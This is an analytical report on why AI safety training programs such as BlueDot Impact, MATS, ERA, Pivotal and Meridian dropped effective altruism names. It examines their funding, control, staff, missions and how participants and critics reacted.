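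The people that training programs want to recruit may differ from the average adult. A computer science student at Berkeley or a civil servant who works on technology is more likely to have read about Sam Bankman-Fried. Rethink Priorities also asked how much people liked ideas in the abstract, which may not predict whether they would apply for a fellowship. Each person rated several items, so the ratings partly reflect comparisons between those items. The researchers called the studies pilots and warned against relying on them too heavily.

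In a third experiment, about 1,400 American adults saw either a mild or a more provocative description of each of eight causes. For AI, the mild description mentioned making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", while the provocative one mentioned the extinction of humanity. People generally liked the provocative descriptions less, but there was no apparent difference for pandemics, even though the provocative version mentioned the possible destruction of humanity. The descriptions also differed in other ways, so the experiment can't show that words like "extinction" put people off.

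People who campaign on AI have other reasons to avoid talking about existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about it have failed to produce lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection to their own lives. The paper is about mobilizing the public, not recruiting researchers, but an organizer could find its argument convincing without considering effective altruism's reputation.

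None of this evidence could have guided the training programs when they changed their names. The British study weighted its answers by how people had voted in the July 2024 general election, so it was completed after BlueDot, MATS, ERA and Pivotal had all made the change. Rethink Priorities noted that earlier debates about labels had taken place with almost no data. It also set up six prediction markets on its results, and the forecasters got four wrong. For example, they expected British people to prefer "effective altruism" to "global catastrophic risk reduction". Organizers who chose names by instinct may have been just as wrong about what outsiders would like.

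### The funder changes its own labels

Open Philanthropy changed the categories in which it listed training programs during the same period that the programs were changing their names. In 2023, it recommended £21,200 to Cambridge Effective Altruism for Cambridge AI Safety Labs, which paired students with experienced supervisors. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy describe this grant in identical words, except that Good Ventures lists it under "growing and empowering the EA community" and Open Philanthropy lists it under growing "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". The Chicago fellowship's $285,000 grant from May 2023 and ERA's grant from January 2023 have the same two labels.

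Most likely, Open Philanthropy renamed the category and updated its own website, while Good Ventures left its older entries alone. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Groups Team Support (EVF USA)*, about an October 2023 grant, already has the new wording. That would put the change between May and October 2023, unless someone wrote the descriptions long after the awards.

The October grant also shows how little the category reveals about the recipient. Open Philanthropy listed the grant under global catastrophic risks, even though it went to the charity named after effective altruism, to support the team that helps the movement's groups.

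The team that made these grants also changed its name. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* says the team was "formerly known as 'Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)'" but doesn't explain the change. The new name fits the shift toward specific causes that the working group discussed. It also dropped "effective altruism" and "longtermism", one of which later did worst in Rethink Priorities' experiments. The staff may have been thinking of reputation, but they also had a plain reason to choose a name that described the problem they wanted people to work on.

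Open Philanthropy's own change of name, to Coefficient Giving, had little to do with a damaged reputation. Its staff said they now worked with many donors, but outsiders still saw them as an arm of Good Ventures. People also confused them with better-known organizations. "Open" had referred partly to unusual transparency, such as publishing notes on most conversations with experts, which they had given up as they grew. They didn't mention effective altruism's reputation, and the old name had never referred to the movement. The new name even contains "efficient", which they said reflected their "unusual focus on cost-effectiveness".

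### How far the evidence supports each motive

Independence is the best-supported explanation for MATS's name change, since it dropped SERI's initials while separating from SERI. BlueDot's founders left EA Cambridge to run their own organization, and Consultants for Impact named independence as a goal. Independence doesn't explain ERA's second name change or CHERI's, since neither old name referred to a parent organization.

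A narrower focus could explain the name changes at ERA in 2024, when it stopped taking projects on nuclear war and climate change, and at CLR in 2020. BlueDot also narrowed its focus, to courses, but that didn't require a name like "BlueDot". Arcadia and Pivotal, however, seem to have wanted names that would leave room for other projects.

Several organizations had good reason to want a more distinctive name. CERI, CHERI and SERI sounded alike, as did the Effective Altruism Foundation and the Centre for Effective Altruism. But a wish to be understood can't be why anyone chose "BlueDot", "Pivotal", "Arcadia" or "Meridian", because a stranger couldn't tell from these names what the organizations do. That wish explains course titles such as "Biosecurity" much better. Vague names are useful to an organization that expects its work to change or doesn't want its name to put anyone off.

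Shiralkar and Consultants for Impact both explicitly aimed for a wider audience, and organizers' experience with student groups suggests that this was reasonable. That aim overlaps with concern about reputation, though, because dropping a label attracts more people only if some of them dislike it or don't understand it. The surveys suggest that the general public doesn't understand the label, but they can't show whether the students and professionals these programs wanted disliked it or didn't understand it.

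Damage from the FTX scandal is a plausible contributing motive for some of the changes from 2023 onward, but there is no proof that it was the main motive for any of them. It's most plausible for Meridian, Arcadia and Consultants for Impact, which removed the words "effective altruism" from their names after senior people in the movement had judged that the brand had suffered. It's less plausible for MATS, ERA and Pivotal, because the scandal was about effective altruism and their old names didn't contain those words. If ERA's organizers disliked "existential risk" by 2024, they more likely worried that it sounded alarming or odd than that it would remind applicants of FTX.

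## Did funding, control, staff or purpose change with the names?

Open Philanthropy funded BlueDot, MATS, ERA and Meridian after they changed their names, and usually described the money as continuing earlier support. It had also funded Pivotal before Pivotal changed its name. Founders and leaders mostly stayed. The organizations' aims changed more, generally toward AI, but only ERA clearly narrowed its aims around the time it changed its name.

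### Who pays for MATS?

According to MATS's published donor list, 95.8% of its cash donations in 2025 came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Good Ventures. Good Ventures is Coefficient Giving's main backer, so it makes sense to count them as one funder. Coefficient Giving gave $15,453,260 and Good Ventures gave $4,558,450, for a total of $20,011,710 out of $20,891,404.

The other donors gave $879,694 in total. About half of that came from BERI, MATS's former fiscal sponsor, and a third from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. AI companies also give MATS credits for using their models, on a much smaller scale. MATS valued Google's credits at $100,000 in November 2025 and OpenAI's at $120,000 in March 2026.

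MATS looks less dependent on Open Philanthropy in 2024 if only direct donations are counted. It lists $6,248,394 in cash donations for that year, including at least $3,382,029 from Open Philanthropy, or 54%. It's unclear who gave another $660,000 in December, but if that was also Open Philanthropy, its share was 65%. A further $1.5 million came from BERI as it handed over the program, and Open Philanthropy had been paying BERI to support MATS. If all of that $1.5 million was originally Open Philanthropy's, its share was 78% without the December money and 89% with it.

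The same calculation is impossible for the years when the program was called SERI MATS, because other organizations held its money and MATS's list starts in 2024. But the grants form an unbroken series. Open Philanthropy described its November 2023 support as following its June 2023 support for SERI's program, and its 2024 grants to MATS Research as following the November support.

Smaller donors have never given nearly enough to replace this money. Kidd's profile on Manifund lists more than 40 gifts to MATS over about three years, some of only $10. The gifts total about $290,000, including $230,000 from two of them.

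The size of the program depended on this funding. Rocket and colleagues reported that a shortage of money limited the number of participants in summer 2023, so MATS's leaders rationed places among the mentors. They gave more places to mentors whose work they thought would benefit most, up to the number each was willing to supervise.

### Where did BlueDot's $71 million come from?

BlueDot's grants from the same funder became much larger after it took its new name. In mid-2023 Open Philanthropy recommended £300,000, or $388,890, for general support, according to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)*, a copy of the funder's record. In 2025 it recommended $25,649,888 over three years, according to Good Ventures. That is about 22 times as much per year, if the 2023 grant was meant to last one year.

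Another grant came between these two, in August 2024. Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* lists it as $4,977,548 over two years. The funder cut it by about half, to $2,468,511, in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*. The funder may have canceled the second year because it was preparing the much larger grant, but neither page gives a reason.

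The funder describes each of these grants as following an earlier one, going back to June 2022, when the course team was still part of EA Cambridge or was just leaving it.

BlueDot's own fundraising totals imply that other donors gave only a small share of its money before 2026. It reports raising $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, which nearly match the two big grants. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio*, a post probably written in late 2025, puts the total since 2022 at $34 million. Open Philanthropy's three grants from 2023 to 2025 come to $28.5 million with the reduced figure for 2024, or $31.0 million with the original one. That is 84% or 91% of the total, and slightly more counting its 2022 support.

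By August 2026, BlueDot Impact was reporting that it had raised $71 million in total. It doesn't name the donors, and the source of the additional $37 million doesn't seem to be public. Coefficient Giving's share of the total would have fallen to between 40% and 44% if it gave none of that $37 million, and would be well over 90% if it gave all of it.

The few available clues suggest that Coefficient Giving provided at least part of BlueDot's funding. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 EA Forum guide to the field's donors, says its totals may count some money twice and gives Coefficient Giving's donations to BlueDot as an example. But a single donor made rich by the AI boom could also have given tens of millions. BlueDot may have diversified its funding in 2026, and it could settle the question by publishing a list of its funders, like MATS's.

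BlueDot, itself a grant recipient, has also begun to make grants. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced in *Career development and transition funding* that for several weeks it and BlueDot would jointly assess applications from individuals who wanted money to study or change careers. Coefficient Giving kept the final decision on each application.

The same page describes a software engineer at Microsoft who took a BlueDot course, then won one of these grants to study machine learning and eventually joined the UK AI Security Institute. The funder therefore paid for both the course and the engineer's later study of machine learning.

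### Grants to ERA, Pivotal and Meridian

The smaller organizations don't appear to publish lists of donors, so the grants they received can show that support continued but not what share of their income it made up.

ERA has the clearest series of grants, which began in 2022 while the fellowship still belonged to CERI. In January 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a further grant, which it described as following the previous year's support. The size of this last grant is uncertain because the description gives £809,000 and "approximately $832,814", but £809,000 was worth about $1 million at the time. Someone may have updated only one figure.

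Open Philanthropy lists two grants totaling $286,500 for Pivotal's summer fellowship. It gives CHERI's full name as the recipient and adds "now Pivotal Research" in brackets, so it treats CHERI and Pivotal as the same organization.

Meridian received much more from Open Philanthropy after its change of name than it is known to have received before. In September 2024, four months after the change, Open Philanthropy recommended $957,080 over three years for events, fellowships, office costs and salaries, according to Good Ventures' *Meridian — Operating Costs*. The year before, it had recommended £21,200 to the same company for a student research project. Because the two grants paid for such different things, the increase is weak evidence of how the funder felt about the name.

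### What a shared funder proves

MATS depends on Coefficient Giving, which provides 96% of its donations. If Coefficient Giving stopped giving, MATS would have to find about $20 million a year elsewhere or shrink drastically. Its leaders surely know this, and may avoid decisions Coefficient Giving would dislike even if nobody there asks them to.

Funding from Coefficient Giving doesn't show that the charity's staff share the funder's effective altruist beliefs. According to Longterm Wiki, Coefficient Giving has also paid for housing advocacy in Washington State, an assessment of air-quality grants and drug research at the company Exscientia.

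One could reply that those grants came from different programs with different aims. The team that funds most of the training organizations exists to bring more people into work on global catastrophic risks, and it can choose groups whose priorities it likes. When Coefficient Giving funds individuals' career changes, it also favors applicants who have already thought hard about such risks or about the distant future. A grant from this team is therefore some evidence of shared priorities. It still isn't evidence of membership in a movement, because an organization can agree that AI might cause a catastrophe but reject everything else effective altruists tend to believe.

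AI safety charities also have few other places to get money. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, and the next largest donor, Longview Philanthropy, about $60 million. Its 2025 figures total roughly $554 million, so Coefficient Giving's share was about 72%. These are rough estimates and leave out what governments and AI companies spend on their own research. But with a share that large, an AI safety charity with no interest in effective altruism would probably still apply to Coefficient Giving first. MATS's 96% is high even for this field, and BlueDot's share before 2026 was also above the average.

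A charity can depend on a funder without being controlled by it. A funder controls a charity if it can appoint the board, veto senior staff or set the curriculum, and there is no sign that Coefficient Giving can do any of these at the five organizations. It gave BlueDot money for "general support", which leaves BlueDot free to decide how to spend it. A three-year grant also gives the recipient some protection if the funder suddenly changes its mind, though the funder's revision of the 2024 grant shows that even a multi-year amount can change.

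The most concrete example of funders influencing a program comes from MATS in 2023. After the summer program, 33 participants applied to continue their research for several more months, and MATS accepted 25. It chose them based on mentors' endorsements, grades for research plans and whether applicants had won outside funding, typically from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. Rocket and colleagues called this funding "an important input" because it gave MATS another opinion of each applicant's research.

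The Long-Term Future Fund began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and one of the fund's grantmakers ran a workshop for MATS participants on how to apply. Funders close to effective altruism therefore had some influence over who stayed in the program during the autumn when MATS stopped using SERI's name. MATS's leaders chose this arrangement and still made the final decisions, so the funders' influence fell well short of control. But it mattered more to an individual participant than whether "SERI" appeared on the website.

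### Directors and voters

The founders gained formal control of BlueDot when they registered their own company. A British company has to report anyone who holds more than a quarter of its votes. Companies House's *Company Overview for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)* lists three people with significant control, including William Saunter and James (Jamie) Bernardi. Companies House lists Saunter as holding between a quarter and half of the votes since the company's first day. The third is presumably Dewi Erwan, a director since the same day. Connor Campbell became a director in July 2025.

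Legal control of BlueDot differed from that of EA Cambridge. Erwan had run EA Cambridge as executive director, but Eve McCormick was a director of its company and one of the people who legally controlled it. From June 2023, BlueDot's founders held votes in their own company. The British register may no longer show everyone who controls BlueDot, because it has since moved its headquarters to San Francisco and would not have to report the board of any American charity there.

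Control of Meridian changed both before and after its name did. McCormick resigned as a director on June 5, 2023, according to Companies House's *Eve Ellen MCCORMICK*, and gave up her legal control three days later. Companies House's *Company Overview for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)* shows the company registered a new controlling person that month, 11 months before it became Meridian. The person who set up the company under its old name therefore probably did not choose the new one.

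Meridian's board changed again in the spring of 2026. Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Richard Moulange and Glen Webster became directors in May. An early June summary of the company's Companies House filings lists five managers, none of whom had served for more than about two months. Apparently nobody who was on the board when the company dropped "Effective Altruism" was still there two years later.

MATS also gained formal independence, from BERI, when it became a charity with its own bylaws and conflict-of-interest policy. The American charity has since set up a British company, MATS Research UK Ltd, for its London branch, and controls it completely as its only member. MATS publishes both organizations' founding documents on a page that doesn't name its directors, so readers of that page can't tell whether anyone from BERI or an effective altruism organization sits on the board.

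Even less is public about who controls ERA and Pivotal. In August 2025, ERA named two partners, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a partner doesn't necessarily have a say in how a charity is run. By April 2024, Pivotal's leaders had stopped calling it a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland, which suggests it was making its own decisions. There isn't enough evidence to say whether legal control of either organization changed at the same time as its name.

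### Who stayed

The people who named BlueDot had run the courses at EA Cambridge, and one of them, Erwan, is now BlueDot's chief executive.

Most of his colleagues are new, however. BlueDot had five staff when it published *Startup studio* and 20 by August 2026, so at least 15 of them joined within about a year. It plans to reach 50, and most of its staff will soon be people who arrived after the old name, the first courses and the link to EA Cambridge were in the past. This growth will probably loosen BlueDot's connection to the movement more than the new name did, unless it recruits mainly from within the movement.

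Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith took over MATS from its founders before it dropped "SERI" from its name. Both helped write the 2023 retrospective that used the shorter name. Kidd now describes himself as chief executive and co-founder of MATS Research, the independent charity.

Kidd is open about his background. Erwan interviews him in *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, an episode of the podcast BlueDot Stories. According to the episode's summary, discovering effective altruism during his doctorate changed the course of his career. BlueDot mentions the movement there but leaves it out of its own history.

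Kidd also still supports the movement's activities. Manifund gives him a budget for grants to projects he chooses, and he has granted $500 for emergency travel to EA Global, the movement's main conference series, in New York in 2025. He has also funded a strategy forum for animal advocates and events on AI and animals. These subjects interest many effective altruists but have little to do with MATS's program. The grants are his personal choices, and other MATS staff may have different interests.

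The organizations' leaders also know each other well. Erwan is a mentor at MATS, where he supervises people who want to start organizations or bring more people into AI safety, according to MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*. Räuker worked at ERA before becoming co-director of Pivotal. Shiralkar led the move from CERI to ERA, and Häberli was a leader of both CHERI and Pivotal, so each program kept a familiar leader after its name changed.

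### How the missions changed

In 2022 BlueDot Impact announced broad aims about high-impact careers and pressing problems, without mentioning AI or catastrophe. It used similar wording in mid-2024 in *AI Safety Specialist*, a job advertisement for someone to design AI safety courses. BlueDot also wrote there that it grew out of a nonprofit that helped Cambridge students find high-impact careers. That is more informative than its current story about reading groups, but neither account names EA Cambridge.

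By 2025 BlueDot Impact's mission was specifically about AI. The funder described it as building the workforce needed to "safely navigate transformative AI", and BlueDot Impact used nearly the same words on its website. The mission changed about three years after the founders chose the name "BlueDot", so a plan to work only on AI can't easily explain that choice.

The staff then adopted a wider mission, to "build the workforce that protects humanity", which they still use. *Startup studio* already used this phrase at about the time other pages gave the AI version. In that post, the staff announced a plan to recruit experienced entrepreneurs, starting with people who could stockpile protective masks for pandemics. They imagined an attacker releasing ten pathogens at once, each killing a fifth of the people it infected. Without masks, they argued, workers who supply food, water and power would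 stay at home, and civilization might collapse.

This is more openly about catastrophe than anything in the 2022 announcement. The staff still don't use "existential risk" as a label, but a newcomer will understand the subject at least as well from "critical problems threatening civilization" as from the old term. BlueDot dropped effective altruism's name in 2022 but later became more explicit about the fears that many effective altruists have, so any milder image the founders may have wanted from the new name didn't last.

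BlueDot, which began in a student group, also changed whom it sought as participants. For the new project it looked for "serial entrepreneurs rather than junior talent". It believed the number of people working full-time on AI safety needed to grow from about 2,000 to 100,000 by 2030, which would require recruiting far beyond any one movement.

ERA's change of purpose is easier to connect with its change of name. Shiralkar's aim in December 2022 was to reduce the chance of "an existential catastrophe" of any kind. By the time ERA dropped its full name, it had stopped accepting projects on climate change and nuclear war. In August 2025 ERA said it aimed to reduce "catastrophic risks from frontier AI", meaning the most advanced systems. This aim is limited to advanced AI but includes catastrophes that are not existential. ERA had also begun to emphasize technical governance, the use of technical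 tools to make AI rules effective, and to look for entrepreneurs as well as researchers.

MATS seems to have kept much the same selection aims after it dropped "SERI" from its name. In summer 2023, its leaders chose mentors mainly for how much their research might reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Ten of the 15 mentors had also taught in the previous winter's program, under the old name. Participants had to submit a plan explaining which danger from AI their research addressed and how it would help, and MATS used the grades to decide who could continue.

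The set course that year was Alignment 201, from BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals. It can't have shaped participants' views much, because only about 15% attended all four discussion meetings and a quarter attended none. Many mentors set their own reading instead, and some told participants to give the course a low priority. Finding out whether the content of MATS changed would therefore mean comparing what mentors taught from year to year, which would be much harder than comparing official course lists.

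MATS later added governance and security to its subjects, and Erwan's participants can spend the program planning a startup or designing AI workshops for policymakers. These projects are still about AI, so MATS widened the kinds of work it supports without changing the problem it works on.

Pivotal's aims changed little at first. When it was called CHERI, its grant was for students who researched "topics related to global catastrophic risks", and the organizers used the same phrase when they announced the new name. Meridian changed from a company that supported an effective altruism community into one that ran a shared office. Its members in late 2024 still included people working on global health and animal welfare, so it had not narrowed its scope to AI.

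The table compares the five organizations before and after their changes of name.

| Organization | Funding | Control | Founders and leaders | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Same main funder through 2025, with much larger grants; source of about $37 million unknown | From EA Cambridge to a company the founders control | Same founders; most staff joined later | From pressing problems in general to AI by 2025, then "protects humanity" |
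| MATS | Same main funder; 96% of listed cash donations in 2025 | From a sponsored project to an independent charity | Kidd and Smith led it before and after | Reducing catastrophic risk from AI; more kinds of work later |
| ERA | Same funder under CERI's name and both of ERA's | Left CERI in 2022; current board unclear | Shiralkar founded both CERI and ERA | From existential risks in general to catastrophic risks from frontier AI |
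| Pivotal Research | Same funder before and after | Tie to EA Switzerland ended on an unknown date; current board unclear | Häberli stayed and became co-director with Räuker | Global catastrophic risks under both names in 2024 |
| Meridian | Same funder; a much larger grant after the change | New controlling person 11 months before the change; new directors in 2026 | Harling was a director before the change; the 2026 board was new | From supporting an effective altruism community to running a shared office for several fields |

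## How did participants and critics read the new names?

Most complaints about organizations that drop effective altruism's name come from inside the movement. Outside critics have hardly mentioned the new names, because they identify the network by its donors. Participants have written almost nothing about them. The only published reactions to the names of BlueDot, MATS, ERA and Pivotal are a few comments on the EA Forum, far too few to show how common any view is.

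### A joke about disowning the movement

Anna Weldon's *Centre for Effective Altruism Is No Longer "Effective Altruism"-Related* (2025) is a mock press release for April Fools' Day. In it, the movement's central charity gives up the label but keeps its staff, methods and goals. A spokesperson says the most effective way to do good is "to deny any association with Effective Altruism".

Weldon mocked organizations that had grown with the movement's support and then distanced themselves from it. Weldon accused them of taking the movement's money, contacts and ideas, then leaving other people to maintain the community and answer for its problems. The spokesperson describes this as "keeping all the benefits of a community while refusing to contribute". Weldon also raised the worry that these organizations were making it harder for future projects to get the same support, which they may need.

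Forum users upvoted the post to nearly 500 points. Most commenters joined in the joke, and one declared themselves "EA-adjacent-adjacent". Another called the post "valid commentary". The most serious reply argued that movements decline when respected leaders play down their ties, because the public image gets worse and new leaders become harder to attract. A reader of the Consultants for Impact announcement had raised a similar concern. No commenter on the post defended an organization that had dropped the label.

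Weldon named no organizations, and many readers may have thought of the AI company Anthropic. That spring, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* made a similar charge in earnest. It listed the company's links to the movement, noting, for example, that the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on a trust with potential control over Anthropic.

Lizka (2023) joked about avoiding the effective altruist label before most of the training programs' name changes. *It's "The EA-Adjacent Forum" now*, posted on April 1, 2023, announced that the EA Forum was changing its name because its staff weren't comfortable calling themselves effective altruists. At that point MATS was still recruiting as SERI MATS, and Pivotal was still CHERI. Lizka was making fun of people who avoided the label, rather than organizations that had removed it.

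Part of Weldon's charge fits the training programs, which mostly kept their main funder and their leaders. "Refusing to contribute" fits them less well, since Ryan Kidd of MATS has paid for travel to one of the movement's conferences, Meridian's office hosts the Cambridge student group, and BlueDot now gives grants to newcomers. The programs' main funder also gave its money for work on AI and other catastrophic risks, so a program that does this work has done what it was funded to do, whatever it thinks of the movement. This may not satisfy a volunteer who spent years running a student group, sent its best members to these programs and now has to defend the movement without their help.

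### Why people call themselves "EA-adjacent"

A week after Weldon's joke, the forum user Mjreard offered an explanation in *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* (2025). Mjreard argued that members wrongly believed they could have prevented the FTX fraud, and that their expectation of blame from outsiders came only from how central the movement was to their own lives.

Commenters suggested other reasons for avoiding the effective altruist label. One had lost faith in the movement's leaders well before FTX failed, and also thought that outsiders couldn't tell its factions apart. This person compared using the label to telling someone who knows only about Mormons that you are a Christian. Another compared it to admitting that you are a Yankees fan before predicting that they will win the World Series, because listeners will discount the prediction. A British commenter said that many people who worked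 on the movement's causes had avoided the label before 2020.

These people were explaining their own behavior, and an organization may have different reasons. But the Yankees comparison applies fairly well to organizations too, because a program that trains people for government work has good reason to worry that its graduates' advice will be discounted by officials who see them as members of a movement.

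One commenter found it hard to tell why they avoided the label. They might tell themselves it was strategic, to persuade someone to care about AI safety or to protect their organization from future scandals, when the main reason was really the label's low status. Organizers of training programs could have the same difficulty, so even a sincere explanation of a new name may be incomplete.

The closest thing to a comment on the programs' names as a group appeared under Pivotal Research's 2024 announcement. A reader claimed to be shocked that the movement now had two "Blue Dots" and two "Pivotals", without "effective", "institute" or "initiative" in any of the names. This is weak evidence of how people saw the move away from effective altruist names, because the reader was teasing the movement for reusing the same few words in its names, and "institute" and "initiative" have nothing to do with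 effective altruism. The reader also still counted BlueDot and Pivotal as part of the movement, so the new names had not misled this person.

### Outside critics look at ideas and money

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (WIRED, November 30, 2022) that effective altruism was driving AI research and creating a race to build harmful systems, "ironically in the name of 'AI safety'". On this view, the label "AI safety" is itself misleading, so a program that adopted it in place of "effective altruism" would have made things worse.

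Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later grouped effective altruism with six other ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They argued that these ideas lie behind the race to build artificial general intelligence, including the work of people who say they want to make it safe. They were criticizing beliefs, so their argument would apply equally whether a program was called SERI MATS or MATS.

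Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* (2024) makes nearly the opposite complaint about labels, accusing the movement of presenting itself as evidence-based giving to the world's poor and then turning to AI doom. If that is right, the old name was the misleading one because it attracted people who wanted to fight poverty, a problem that a course called "Technical AI Safety" doesn't have.

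Journalists have mainly written about money. In July 2023, Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post reported on campus AI safety groups in an article that the Anchorage Daily News also ran, as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). She wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent to work against rogue AI. Groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in a year and a half, and Open Philanthropy's new fellowship could pay an undergraduate leader up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for the group's expenses.

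Tiku came closer than most outside critics to alleging concealment, but about an email rather than a name. In September, Gabriel Mukobi, who had joined Stanford's effective altruism club and then started an AI safety group, emailed student mailing lists to advertise a seminar. The email warned of "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment" but mentioned neither effective altruism nor longtermism. Mukobi sent it about two months before FTX went bankrupt, so the scandal can't explain the omission. ERA's name change was different because it removed the words "existential risk".

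Mukobi had already described the group's origins publicly in *The Tree of Life* (2022), a plan for the group posted on the forum LessWrong. The plan aimed to do far more for the field than Stanford's effective altruism group had done, and drew on plans by an organizer at Georgia Tech's effective altruism group. Students could have found this by searching for the new group, but would not have known to look from the email alone.

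Tiku's story about the movement's influence also mentioned the "AI Safety Fundamentals" curriculum, despite the new name, as one of the resources that donor-funded organizations gave student leaders. BlueDot was running the course by then, but Tiku doesn't comment on the change of host.

Stephen Luby, who helped found SERI, told Tiku that nobody needs to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns about AI. This may be the best reply to critics who treat AI safety as a front for effective altruism. Paul Edwards, the other faculty founder, was more critical. Edwards still considered climate change a bigger threat and disliked the way online forums had replaced expert review. An Open Philanthropy employee, writing under *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, thanked Tiku for hearing the funder's side and defended the student groups it had supported.

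Three months later, Brendan Bordelon applied the same approach to a policy fellowship in his Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who know about AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen of them. Bordelon warned that the network might crowd out other worries about AI and benefit the leading AI companies connected to it.

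According to TYT (2023), an online news program, Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship had no particular policy goals, didn't select people for belief in long-term AI risks and included fellows who disagreed about them. His reply answers the suggestion that every fellow believes in those risks, but it doesn't explain why the funder paid for the program. One commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* accused Politico of a history of bad-faith coverage, but thought the funders' relationships with AI companies deserved discussion.

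Horizon is a useful comparison because its name contains neither "effective altruism" nor "existential risk", yet the Washington Examiner still linked it to effective altruism. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cited $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. A reporter who treats such funding as evidence of a link can connect almost any American or British AI safety charity with effective altruism, since one funder supplies so much of the field's money.

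By late 2025 some critics were describing the network in their own terms. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC News after NBC reported that the company had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticized it. OpenAI's complaint was that the reporter's pay came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose fellowship places journalists in newsrooms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. A training program can't get rid of that label by renaming itself, because its opponents chose the label.

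None of these outside critics objected to the names BlueDot, MATS, ERA or Pivotal. They complained about influence, funding and beliefs, and would have done so even if every program had kept its old name.

### What participants have said

No participant in the four programs seems to have published an account of whether they knew about the link to effective altruism when they applied, or whether it mattered to them. Several accounts of how people came to AI safety give an idea of how varied the participants are.

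For *Alignment participant user interviews* (2024), BlueDot's staff interviewed people who had taken its June 2024 course. Some participants wanted to move into AI safety, and others wanted to talk about it better or were curious. A few had misunderstood what the course was about but stayed because they found it interesting. Some thought it spent too much time on near-term risks, and an equal number thought it spent too much on long-term ones. The second group said the long-term risks sounded like science fiction and found the style of some readings "weird".

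The summary doesn't mention effective altruism, but this is weak evidence that participants didn't care about it, because the staff asked about readings and discussion sessions. The staff also managed to interview only people who had finished the main part of the course, so they would have missed anyone who discovered the connection and left annoyed.

Individual accounts differ in whether they cite effective altruism as an influence. In ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* (2025), Kyle, a former Microsoft engineer, says he began doing research after reading a paper on the language model GPT-3 and "getting into Effective Altruism". ERA published this on its own website, so it evidently doesn't remove the movement's name from fellows' biographies. By contrast, the radar engineer Milos Borenovic, a guest on BlueDot Stories, became uneasy after ChatGPT came out and worried that AI would widen the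 gap between rich and poor. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer recommends the course for its content and describes changing projects because of the unit on interpretability.

Staff biographies at MATS show the same mixture. One research manager had started effective altruism groups in two California cities. Another had spent seven years analyzing data for the Seattle Mariners baseball team, then changed careers after taking courses from BlueDot and AI Safety Camp, another training program.

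These cases support the best defense of the new names. The old label would have been wrong for many of the people who carried it on their CVs, and it could have kept some of them from applying. Student organizers had made a similar argument before FTX failed. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* introduced a separate team for students with technical skills, which its organizers set up knowing that the university already had outreach on effective altruism and existential risk.

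The defense justifies changing a program's name better than it justifies leaving the program's origins off its history page. A hospital founded by nuns that treats and employs people of every religion can reasonably choose a name without a saint in it, but patients would still expect its history to mention the nuns.

The clearest account of an organization that deliberately stopped mentioning effective altruism comes from outside AI safety. One for the World asks students to pledge at least 1% of their future income to effective charities. In mathbabe's *An interview with someone who left Effective Altruism* (2024), an anonymous former employee said the charity had made a "conscious decision" to do this. The employee thought it was because of scandals, including Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud and allegations of sexual harassment. Many of the students who led its chapters hadn't really known what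 effective altruism was until they started working with the charity.

This is one person's recollection, and the charity's managers may remember it differently. Even so, at least one organization close to the movement probably did what skeptics suspect the training programs of doing. The former employee complained instead about how strategically the movement recruited 19-year-olds and how much of a person's life it tried to shape, from career to diet. Someone who shares those concerns would want to know about a program's link to the movement before joining, even if the program never asks anyone to become an effective altruist.

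### Could an applicant find out?

Leaving a fact out of a name amounts to concealment only if applicants would want to know it and the organization makes it hard to find. The organizations differ on both their origins and their funders.

BlueDot Impact does the worst job of disclosing its origins, since its history page names neither EA Cambridge nor any donor. The summary it wrote for AI tools leaves out even the University of Cambridge and begins with the organization's founding in 2022. An applicant who asks a chatbot about BlueDot may therefore get an answer that starts after the break with EA Cambridge.

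BlueDot's report *2022 AI alignment course impact* exists in two versions. The one on BlueDot's own blog names the two people who ran the course that year, and the same sentence in the EA Forum version adds that they were working at EA Cambridge. The two texts differ in other small ways too, and it isn't clear which came first. The writer may have cut the mention of EA Cambridge for outsiders, or added it for forum readers who would recognize the name.

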